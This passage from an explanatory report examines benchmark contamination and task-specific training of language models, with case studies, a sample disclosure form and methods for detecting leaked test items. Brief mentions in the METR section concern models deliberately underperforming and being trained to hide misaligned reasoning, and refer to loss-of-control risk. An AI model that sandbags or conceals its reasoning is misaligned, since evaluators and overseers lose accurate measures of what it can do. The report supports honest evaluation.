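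The footnote also covers only one kind of exposure. According to Epoch AI, CursorBench tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor reported in the main text of the announcement that Grok 4.5's training had included trillions of tokens of data on how people and agents work in Cursor, but did not connect this with the score. The model may therefore have had a great deal of practice on the same kind of material as the test, even without the snapshot.

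Cursor also did not publish a comparison that might have revealed the size of the advantage. The leaderboard for version 4.0, which has new and longer problems, omits Grok 4.5 and lists its successors without an asterisk. Opus 5 at high effort scored 44.7% on the new version, according to Cursor. If Grok 4.5's score had dropped much more than Opus 5's, that would have been some evidence that the snapshot had helped Grok 4.5 on the old problems.

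### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

The most detailed disclosure concerned an error that outsiders found. In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Late in pre-training, the team had deliberately included QA-base, a collection of reworded English and German questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. People who examined the published dataset soon found that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

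Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trace the error to a default label on the Hugging Face platform. GPQA has no training split, only a single set of questions, which the platform labels "train". The team's software selected splits by name, so it included the whole test in the training data. An audit found the same error with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. The team had not reported scores on these three, but it named them so that nobody would later mistake Soofi S's results on them for ability.

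The team had tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and had seen nothing suspicious. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Meanwhile, the model gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond looked normal. We don't know how much of that gain came from the leaked questions, because there is no score from a version trained without them.

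The consortium published a corrected report within two weeks of the launch, according to the dates in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It deleted the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages of all 16 models in the comparison and released a cleaned dataset. Its software now uses a list of approved splits for each benchmark, which addresses the actual cause. The team also now searches its training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that appear in its tests. This search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, since they were reworded and some were also in German.

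Nicolas Flores-Herr, a project participant, cited the incident as evidence that openness works, since outsiders could find the error only because the data was public. This is fair, and a developer with secret data could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. The consortium also reported that a separate evaluation on withheld questions had confirmed its results. Ellamind, the company that ran that evaluation, is a consortium member, so readers should treat the result as an internal check.

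### How many developers report overlap

In October 2024, researchers at Stanford University released *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how 30 developers report overlap for their leading models. Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model's training data contains its test data. A developer passed if it had published its training data, or if it reported overlap for the benchmarks it had used, with specific results and a clear account of its method.

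Nine developers passed. Four of them, including the developers of OLMo and StarCoder 2, had open training data. The other five, which developed GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Apple Intelligence and Writer's Palmyra, had published an analysis or an account of how they filtered their data. Three of the nine disclosed enough to pass only after the researchers contacted them. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The survey found no analysis for the other 20 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

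A developer could pass the survey by publishing its method, even if the method was poor. GPT-4 passed, but Zhang and colleagues also use it as a warning, because OpenAI had reported no contamination for its results on Codeforces programming problems and an outsider then found that the model solved 10 out of 10 older problems and none of the newer ones. The survey also covered only overlap with test data, so a developer could pass without mentioning that it had trained on a benchmark's training split or on thousands of imitations.

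The survey used results published before September 2024, so nine out of 30 is a baseline rather than a current count. The cases from 2026 suggest practice is still very uneven. The Soofi S team listed every source of training data with its size and number of repetitions, while Cursor published a few sentences and no estimate. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed a shared protocol for measuring overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but wide adoption proved difficult because developers had little incentive to be transparent.

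### What the statement should contain

A developer should first identify the checkpoint, the exact saved version that produced the score, and say whether customers get the same one. This would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 and distinguished the two models called o3. Droste and colleagues, for example, name the checkpoint they tested, "iter_1056000". They also report that they ran a further stage of training and discarded it because it brought no clear benchmark gain. Developers should disclose such choices too, because choosing a version by its benchmark scores is a mild form of task-specific training.

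A developer should disclose the test settings along with the checkpoint. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Soofi S scored 9.8% when the software cut its answers short, and 79.4% after the team corrected the settings. An error that large could hide the effect of any training. For o3, the amount of compute alone changed the ARC-AGI score by 12 points.

The next field is the source and amount of task data. The developer should name the benchmark and the split, and give the number of items and how often the model saw each one. It should also mention any rewritten, generated or purchased versions, and any material from the same source as the test, such as Cursor's session data. A percentage of the training data is a poor substitute for these numbers. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for its stage of training, but that came to 3.3 billion tokens. Similarly, we can't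 tell how much practice o3 had from the remark that ARC-AGI puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data.

The developer should state at which training stage it used the data. A few hundred puzzles might have little effect if scattered through pre-training, but a large one if the model attempts them repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' shopping agent improved sharply after very little training of this kind.

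The developer should also describe how it searched for overlap between its training data and the test, including which data it searched, what counted as a match and how many test items matched. It should give the score without those items. Saying only "We checked for contamination" is not enough, because different methods find different things. Zhang and colleagues explain that n-gram searches miss translations, summaries and paraphrases. These searches can also flag harmless matches, such as a stock phrase that appears in many law school admission questions. If the developer did not look for reworded items, it should say so, since Spiesberger and colleagues found them to be common and hard to filter out.

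The most useful numbers to disclose are the scores before and after the task-specific training, measured under the same settings. None of the cases above included a pair of scores that isolated the effect of that training. The two GPQA scores for Soofi S come closest, but the model also trained on trillions of other tokens between them. Ideally, the earlier score should come from a version of the model that had all the training except the task-specific part. Otherwise, a clearly labelled estimate is acceptable, as it is under SPEC's rules.

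Readers also need to know who had access to the test items and answers, who paid for the benchmark and who owns it. If there is an agreement not to train on the items, the developer should state whether it is in writing. Private questions may also stop being private once they are used in a test. Zhang and colleagues point out that when evaluators send questions to a model through a company's servers, the company may store them and use them to train later models.

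The last field is what the developer does not know. Cursor's admission that the impact was unclear is more useful than silence, but the developer should also explain why it is unclear. A reader who sees only "no known contamination" can't tell whether the developer searched the data and found nothing or never searched it.

A developer that discovers a problem may prefer to withdraw the score, as the Soofi S team did with GPQA. OpenAI likewise stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after it found memorised answers, as well as serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. Withdrawal is sensible when a score has lost most of its meaning, but the developer should keep the old score and the explanation on record because others will already have quoted the score.

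### Secrecy, cost and what developers don't know

Developers often treat their training data as a trade secret, and a rival could learn something from a full list of sources. A disclosure statement reveals much less, because it covers only data related to the benchmarks whose scores the developer chooses to publish. Admitting to using a public training split gives away very little, and OpenAI and Meta published overlap analyses for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 without releasing the training data. The Soofi S team could not publish the text of a licensed collection of 193 million newspaper articles, so it published the collection's size and share of the training data.

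A developer has a stronger case for secrecy when it has paid for custom practice tasks, because their number and type could reveal what it plans to build next. It could give the exact figures to the evaluator in confidence and publish a range, such as "between 10,000 and 100,000 tasks", which would still show readers that the practice was extensive.

A disclosure statement, like MTEB's label, can make an honest developer look worse than a silent one. The Soofi S team got bad publicity because it had published its data, while a developer that made the same error but kept its data secret would have kept its GPQA score. This is a serious problem for voluntary disclosure, and it probably helps explain why so few developers in the survey reported overlap. Staying silent will be safer for developers until leaderboards and buyers treat a missing statement as a reason for doubt.

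Naming the checkpoint, the task data and the people with access takes little more than good records. Searching for overlap takes more work, but developers can sometimes use existing tools. Infini-gram mini's Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System, for example, lets anyone submit a benchmark to be checked for contamination. A developer with private data would have to run a similar search on its own computers, but could search a sample if a full search was too expensive.

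Producing a "before" score can be the most expensive part of disclosure. Testing an extra version of a model is often cheap. ARC Prize put the cost of running o3 on all 100 unpublished puzzles at $2,680 at the lower compute setting and $456,000 at the higher one. But if OpenAI had mixed ARC puzzles into o3's general training, it would first have had to train another version without them.

The figures for Soofi S give a rough idea of the computation required. The whole training run took about 253,000 hours of processor time, and the stage with QA-base used about a quarter of the training tokens, so repeating that stage without QA-base would have taken roughly 60,000 hours. A shorter experiment would have taken far less. The final stage that the team discarded used about 0.3 trillion tokens, or about 1% of the total. Two runs of that length, one with the practice questions and one without,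 would have given a useful estimate using about 2% of the original processor time. That is too much to ask for every benchmark in a long table, but reasonable for a score that a release decision or major advertising claim depends on.

Finally, developers may not know what is in their data. The Soofi S team mistakenly believed that QA-base contained only training splits, and Olmo 3's developers made a similar mistake with ZebraLogic. Cursor shared the training of Grok 4.5 with another company. Zhang and colleagues add that developers may not keep good internal records of what went into each stage. This is a reason to ask developers what they looked for and what they found, which they can report truthfully even if they can't promise that nothing slipped through. Outsiders can then test their answers, for instance by giving the model newer questions.

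### A sample statement

Suppose that a developer trains a hypothetical Model A on 5,000 items from the public training split of a hypothetical Benchmark B. Its score rises from 75% to 84%. A complete statement could fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model A, version 2026-11-03, the version that customers use. The "before" score comes from version 2026-10-30, saved just before the practice began. |
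| Test settings | Benchmark B, version 1.2, 1,000 test items. One attempt per item, no tools, same instructions and length limit for both versions. |
| Source and amount of task data | 5,000 of the 7,500 items in the public training split. The model saw each item three times. The developer added no rewritten, generated or purchased items. |
| Training stage | Supervised fine-tuning, as the last stage of training. This stage used no other data. |
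| Choices guided by the benchmark | The developer compared four fine-tuning runs on the other 2,500 training items and kept the best. It did not use test scores to choose. |
| Overlap search | The developer searched all post-training data and a random 5% of pre-training data for shared runs of 13 words, then used embeddings to look for rewordings. It found matches for 27 test items. Without them, the scores are 74.6% before and 83.6% after. |
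| Scores | 75% before and 84% after. The practice turned 120 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones. |
| Access to test items | The test items and answers are public. The evaluation team downloaded them, and the fine-tuning team did not use them. The developer did not fund Benchmark B and has no stake in it. |
| Not known | Whether the other 95% of the pre-training data contains test items. Whether a data supplier used Benchmark B as a model for its exercises. Whether the gain extends to other tests of the same skill. |
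| Date and corrections | 10 November 2026. No corrections so far. |

The counts of changed answers let readers judge how much of the gain could be chance. The net gain is 120 − 30 = 90 items out of 1,000, or 9 percentage points. Because both versions answered the same items, the standard error of the gain is √(150 − 90²/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.7 to 11.3 points. The gain on this benchmark is clearly real, although another fine-tuning run might have produced a somewhat different one.

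Few people who see the score will open the full statement, so the developer should include the most important part wherever it quotes the score, for example "84% after training on 5,000 public practice items, 75% before". This fits in a chart label. Saying that Model A's training "included some publicly available benchmark data" would also be true, but a reader could not tell from it whether the practice had added nothing or nine points.

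## How to check a disclosure

A developer can fill in a disclosure statement honestly and still get it wrong, as the Soofi S team did when it believed that QA-base contained only training splits. An evaluator should therefore check the statement, starting with the most direct evidence available. If the developer gives access to its training data, the evaluator can search it for test items. If not, the evaluator can test the model for signs that it has seen the test items. The developer may be the only one who knows some facts, such as whether it bought practice tasks, so the evaluator has to ask about those.

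### Searching the training data

The search that takes the least computation looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the test and the training data share. A common length is 13 words. The software puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation, and then searches the training data for every run of 13 words in a test question. A 50-word question has 38 such runs, and a single match flags the question. The search is easy to defeat, even by accident. For example, changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th words of that question alters all 38 runs, so the search would miss it.

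Embedding search can find reworded duplicates, which were common in Olmo 3's training data. But the person or language model judging the matches sees only the passages the search retrieves, and so misses any duplicate that ranks too low.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used several searches to compare the 1,535 training tasks they had generated for command-line agents with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks. No test instance shared a run of 13 words with a training task. For each group, they then retrieved up to 20 of the most similar pairs, using shared vocabulary, runs of five words and mathematical expressions. A language model read both tasks in each of the resulting 190 pairs and judged none of the pairs contaminated.

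The audit's clean result is good evidence against copying and light rewording, since even the closest pair scored only 0.083 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared vocabulary. It is weaker evidence against thorough rewording. The three methods used to select pairs for the judge, from almost 5 million possible pairs, all relied on shared words or symbols, so a duplicate in different words might never have reached the judge. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the judge read 15 pairs. The audit also covered only the new tasks, so it doesn't rule out duplicates in the data used to train Qwen3.5-27B, the model that the team fine-tuned.

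*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) audited a much larger pool of 6,072,160 examples from 309 source tasks. The audit found no exact copies of items from six benchmarks. The 13-word search flagged fewer than 1% of the items on five of them, but 275 of 1,324 (20.8%) on MATH-hard, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A match can come from a standard instruction or a common formula, so the team treated the flagged items as candidates for review, but it did not report the outcome of any review. The paper also lists a search for paraphrases and translations as part of the audit, but gives results only for the exact and 13-word searches.

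The contamination rate for MATH-hard could therefore be either zero or more than a fifth. An evaluator could learn more by comparing the model's score on the 275 flagged items with its score on the other 1,049. If the model did much better on the flagged items, the evaluator would next check whether those items were simply easier.

Dates can sometimes replace a search. Part of the pool came from a collection released in October 2021, and GPQA's questions were written about two years later. As Chanda and colleagues point out, those questions can't be in the older data. This argument is very strong when the questions are new and the training data hasn't changed since its release. It doesn't work for the newest part of the pool, Tulu 3, where the team relied on filtering already done by Tulu 3's developers. According to its notes, the filtering software may not remove every match.

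Before comparing audits, an evaluator should also check what each one counts as a match. Zou and colleagues counted copies, minor paraphrases and tasks that differed only in names. The search of Olmo 3's data counted any example that would teach a model enough to solve the test item. The same training data could easily pass the first audit and fail the second.

### Asking the model what it remembers

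When the training data is secret, an evaluator can look for traces of it in the model. Some benchmark authors prepare for this by adding a marker string (or canary string) to every file. This is a long run of random characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data. If they don't, the model may learn the string, and an evaluator can check by giving the model the first half and asking for the rest. If the string is 32 random hexadecimal digits, the second half has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly seen the string.

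A model's ability to complete a benchmark's marker string doesn't prove that it saw the test items, because people also quote these strings when they discuss the benchmark. Failure to complete the string is even weaker evidence that the model didn't see the items. Someone may have copied the questions to another website without the string, or the developer may have deleted the string and kept the questions.

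An evaluator can also ask the model to reproduce test items. In a method that *Clean-Eval* (2023) attributes to Golchin and Surdeanu, the evaluator gives the model the beginning of an item and the name of the dataset split, then checks how closely the model's continuation matches the original. OpenAI automated a more persistent version of this method for SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

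OpenAI said it dropped the benchmark in February 2026 because many of the tests rejected correct solutions and because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It recommended that other developers drop it too.

The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the software Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

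OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the problem, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A second model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, it could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI had another judge check the strongest cases for such leaks. Anyone who copies the method needs a similar safeguard.

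OpenAI published examples of what the models recalled but not the number of affected tasks, so nobody can use this check to calculate what the scores would have been without the exposure. A model may also benefit from an item it can't recite, or refuse to recite one it has memorized.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such tests when a better programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed. An evaluator can use such problems to detect exposure, because a model that gives the expected answer without enough information to work it out has probably seen the answer before.

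Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When OpenAI ran the same contamination check on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it recommended, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation because of broken tasks, so a benchmark that passes a contamination check can still be a bad test.

### Testing for the published order

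Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a test that doesn't require the model to recite anything. The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which. The evaluator needs the benchmark file and the probability that the model assigns to a given text, but not the training data or the model's weights.

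In the simple version, the evaluator joins all the questions into one long text and records its probability under the model. The evaluator then shuffles the questions m times and records the probability of each shuffled text. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had never seen the file, is

p = (number of shuffled texts more probable than the published one + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

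With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. Getting a lower p-value requires more shuffles, and each shuffle requires running the whole benchmark through the model again.

The team's improved version splits the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each block. For block i, the evaluator calculates

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).

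If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average zero. A t-test then combines the blocks and checks whether the average differs from zero. The p-value can be extremely low without billions of shuffles, because the test needs only a small preference for the published order that recurs across the blocks, even if the model doesn't prefer that order to nearly every alternative.

To check their contamination test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They included each set between 1 and 100 times. The test clearly detected every set that appeared at least 10 times, and sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. They also applied the test to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024)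 uses the same test on open models.

The test controls false alarms well if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If the questions are sorted by topic, a model might find the published order more natural without having seen it. The test is much less reliable at finding contamination. It can miss a file that the model saw only once or twice, and it can't detect one whose questions the developer shuffled before training, as is normal in fine-tuning. It would also be a poor check for SWE-bench Verified, because models could have learned the fixes from separate code repositories and release notes without seeing the benchmark file. The test also requires probabilities that many companies don't let outsiders see.

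Oren and colleagues designed the test to detect accidental contamination, and they explain why no test can guarantee catching deliberate concealment. A developer could in principle hide an encrypted copy of a test set in a model's weights, and an evaluator would find it nearly impossible to detect, even with access to those weights. More simply, a developer who knows how a check works can try to avoid leaving the trace it is designed to find. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against carelessness than against dishonesty.

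### New and reworded items

An evaluator can also write new questions like those in the original test and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model has memorised the old answers, it should do worse on the new questions. This check requires only the ability to query the model. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new problems written to match GSM8K.

The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, the same equating problem Koretz's team faced with school tests. There must also be enough of them to distinguish a real gap in scores from chance. If a model scores about 80% on two sets of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

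Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Clean-Eval* uses a language model to paraphrase each item and to translate it into other languages and back. It then discards versions whose meaning has changed and keeps the remaining one least similar to the original. To simulate contamination, the researchers showed a version of GPT-3 each test item with its answer just before testing it on that item. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of their benchmarks, including COPA, a test of cause and effect.

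| Benchmark | Without the answer shown | Answer shown, original wording | Answer shown, item reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 73.7 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 64.3 | 50.7 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 92.0 | 75.0 |

On MMLU, rewording removed the whole advantage. On GSM8K it removed only about a quarter, perhaps because rewording a sum doesn't change its answer. On COPA, the model scored 15 points lower on the reworded items than it did without any help, so the rewording had probably made the questions harder or less clear. An evaluator who relied on reworded items could therefore miss contamination in mathematics and report it in COPA where there was none. Showing a model the answer just beforehand is also a much stronger form of exposure than including it somewhere in the training data.

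### Putting questions to the developer

Written questions can cover things that leave no trace in the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has used them since it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" and says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Sato, who works at METR, later wrote online that METR had redacted the checklist's exact wording from the published report and that this did not affect the conclusions.

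A table in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarises what OpenAI had told METR, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR states that it did not verify these assurances and assumed that they were true.

None of the assurances in the table concerns training on METR's tasks or similar ones. METR did list a broader assumption, that no training would "cause the result of METR's evaluation to be misleading", and this could cover such training. But the specific assurances under it address only ways a model might look weaker or safer than it is. That focus is understandable in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a score that is too low is the greater worry, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to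 know whether such training had raised the score.

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire, but its post includes neither the questions nor the answers. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR says this did not change its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

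METR also got responses to more than two dozen questions about a risk report by Anthropic, and it tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes further work with developers on alignment, control and the automation of AI research. These documents don't show whether METR has ever asked a developer about training on METR's tasks.

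The wording of such a question matters a great deal. A developer that trained on 100,000 imitations of a test could truthfully answer no to "Was the model contaminated with our test items?" These questions would be harder to answer evasively:

- Did any stage of training use our tasks, or tasks that someone wrote, bought or generated to resemble them? How many?
- Did anyone use scores on our test to choose data or to choose between versions of the model?
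- Who looked into this, and which data did they search?

The evaluator should accept "we don't know" as an answer, ask every developer the same questions, and publish the questions even if some answers have to stay confidential. A written answer is still only the developer's word, but if it is specific, later evidence can contradict it.

### Why practice is harder to find than copying

Almost all of these checks look for a particular test item. An n-gram search looks for the item's words, an order test looks for its place in a file, and a recitation test checks whether the model has memorized it. They therefore can't detect training on the test task that doesn't use the test items.

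Zou and colleagues, for example, audited their 1,535 training tasks and found no contamination, yet training on them raised the model's score by about 14 points on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, which test agents on command-line work. The training tasks were also command-line tasks, with the same five components as Terminal-Bench's, including instructions, a working environment and an automatic check of the result. The model also gained more than 11 points on AutomationBench and VitaBench, which test other practical work, so it probably acquired some broader skill. The audit was not designed to separate that skill from familiarity with this kind of test, so it can't show how much each contributed to the Terminal-Bench gain.

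Chanda and colleagues explain in their audit that their pool contains datasets that exercise the multistep reasoning needed for BBH, one of their benchmarks, and that this doesn't mean it contains BBH's questions. This is correct, but to judge how well prepared the model was, a reader needs to know both whether it trained on related tasks and whether it trained on the test questions.

An evaluator with access to the training data might be able to search for practice directly by adapting Chanda and colleagues' main method. To choose training data, they fine-tuned a small add-on to a model for each of the 309 tasks, then measured how well each resulting model predicted the answers to the other tasks. This took about 128 hours of processor time on high-end chips. An evaluator could fine-tune on each training dataset in the same way and measure how well the resulting model predicted a benchmark's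 answers. If one dataset made the model unusually good at this, that dataset would be useful practice for the benchmark, even if the two shared no questions. Chanda and colleagues didn't build the method for audits, so someone would have to test it on known cases first. It also couldn't distinguish narrow practice from training that improves the skill itself.

### Interpreting the result

The more contamination a check would catch, the more a clean result should lower an evaluator's suspicion. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of contamination at 30%, and the check flags 60% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones. After a clean result, the chance is still 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.665), or about 15%. The evaluator should therefore report what the search covered, for example "no shared runs of 13 words in the post-training data; pre-training data not searched". This result is too weak to justify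 calling the model "uncontaminated", and the check did not examine whether the model had practised for the test.

With the same figures, a positive result raises the chance from 30% to about 84%. An evaluator who runs many checks should use a stricter threshold, because false alarms become more likely. If someone applies an order test to 20 benchmarks that a model has never seen and counts any p-value below 0.05 as positive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Lowering the threshold to 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20) reduces that chance to about 5%, but the simple order test then needs at least 399 shuffles. Even a convincing positive result shows only that the model saw the material, not that anyone cheated or how much the score rose. The evaluator should show the evidence to the developer and ask for the score without the affected items.

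A developer that refuses to answer may be hiding something, but it may also be protecting a trade secret or have poor records. The evaluator can narrow down the reasons by offering to keep the answer confidential and by accepting "we don't know". If the developer still refuses, the innocent explanations become less likely, though the refusal doesn't prove that any particular training took place. The evaluator should publish the refusal next to the score and describe the score as what the model achieved after an unknown amount of task-specific training.

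## How to discount the score of a model trained for the test

An evaluator who knows that a model was trained for a test can adjust for that training in two ways. The first, train-before-test, is to give every model in the comparison the same training for the test before scoring any of them, which requires permission to fine-tune the models. The second is to score the models on an audit benchmark as well, and subtract the part of the gain that doesn't appear there. The audit benchmark has to be a good test of the same skill.

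*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that subtracting a standard amount from every score, though simpler, would erase the differences between models that an audit is supposed to measure. It would take too much from models that hadn't trained for the test and too little from those that had trained for it most.

### Giving every model the same practice

In train-before-test, the evaluator first chooses the practice data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used each benchmark's own training split, the obvious choice when one exists. They required at least 1,000 training examples and used no more than 50,000. If a benchmark had no validation split, they set aside 20% of the training examples for validation.

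The practice data has to match the type of task, but it doesn't have to come from the same benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training models on practice questions for MMLU also removed almost all of the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. An evaluator can borrow practice questions from a similar benchmark, but should search them for test items first.

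The evaluator next has to decide how much practice to give. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that pre-training compute explained 63% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores before any practice, 80% after 6,400 examples, 91% after 16,000 and 95% after 64,000. A few thousand examples were therefore not enough to remove the differences in preparation. A sensible rule is to keep adding practice until the ranking stops changing.

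Models learn at different speeds, so stopping them all at the same step could favour some. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, then kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation split. To save memory, they trained a small add-on to each model instead of changing all its weights. If training didn't help a model, they kept its original result. They then scored the chosen versions on the test split, which they hadn't used for training or selection.

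### Agreement between benchmarks

Benchmarks often rank models in different orders even when they test similar skills. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after train-before-test. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without train-before-test and 88% with it, on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

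Some of the largest changes were between tests of the same subject. Tau for the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The ranking on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had differed from almost all the others, but its average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The rankings could agree across benchmarks and still be wrong. Ranking the models by size, for example, would give the same order on all 24 benchmarks, and scores after practice do tend to rise with pre-training compute. To check this, the team measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. For base models, this ranking, made before any fine-tuning, agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78), so the practice seems to have revealed differences that already existed. For models already tuned to follow instructions,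 the average was only 0.51, perhaps because that tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The team also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, failed to improve after task-specific training. Excluding these benchmarks may make the method look a little more reliable than it is.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of a model's potential. That measure is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune the model for its own work. If the company plans to use the model as sold, the ordinary score is a better guide to the performance it will get.

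### Why further preparation stops paying

A developer who knows that every model will get the same task-specific training could try to stay ahead by training its own model on the task even more. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) explains that this becomes expensive because such training has diminishing returns, and the shared training brings every model to the point where more of it barely raises the score.

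They trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using eight examples per step. With no common training, one of the models could overtake the next with 18 extra steps, or 144 examples. After 3,000 common steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. The second number is extrapolated from curves fitted to 3,000 steps of training, so its exact value means little, but the increase is very large.

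Chen and colleagues also model a leaderboard as a game in which developers weigh the reward for a higher rank against the cost of training. If overtaking the next model costs less than the reward, some developer always has a reason to train a little more, so the competition never settles. If every model first receives enough of the same training, no developer gains from adding more, and the models end up ranked by quality. This conclusion assumes that catching up doesn't get easier for weaker models as scores rise. It also ignores chance in the scores and developers' uncertainty about their rivals. Chen and colleagues add that train-before-test may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts to new training.

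### Practice with a single labelled question

Many benchmarks have no training split, and the choice of substitute training data can change the score a great deal. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public datasets. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They used only one model for this experiment, so it doesn't show that rankings would change. Still, an evaluator should choose the data before seeing any results and use the same data for every model.

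Their alternative to supervised training needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model attempts the labelled question many times, and the training process rewards correct answers. This mainly teaches the model what kind of response the test expects.
2. The model answers each of the benchmark's other questions 32 times. The training process treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it. If 20 of the 32 responses end in "12", those 20 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is right.

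The second stage can help because a model with some ability often gives the right answer more frequently than any single wrong one. Without the first stage, the second can fail badly, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority and so earns the reward every time. On a medical benchmark, a small model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

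The second stage trains the model on the test questions without their answers, which some researchers would call contamination. To see whether this inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. Accuracy also varied by less than 1 point across three random choices of the labelled question.

They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through both stages, this advantage almost disappeared, and the original did better than several of the fine-tuned versions. Much of their apparent gain in reasoning therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the task. But the 27-point figure uses scores from different papers,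 so differences in test settings may explain part of it.

An ordinary test can badly underrate an unprepared model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published MATH500 score of 0.6%, while a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After both stages, the original scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%, which reduced the gap from 49 points to about 6.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that much stronger model's answers) kept a consistent lead. Their training seems to have taught them something that the original, undistilled model couldn't pick up from a little practice. This is evidence that the method doesn't make all models look alike.

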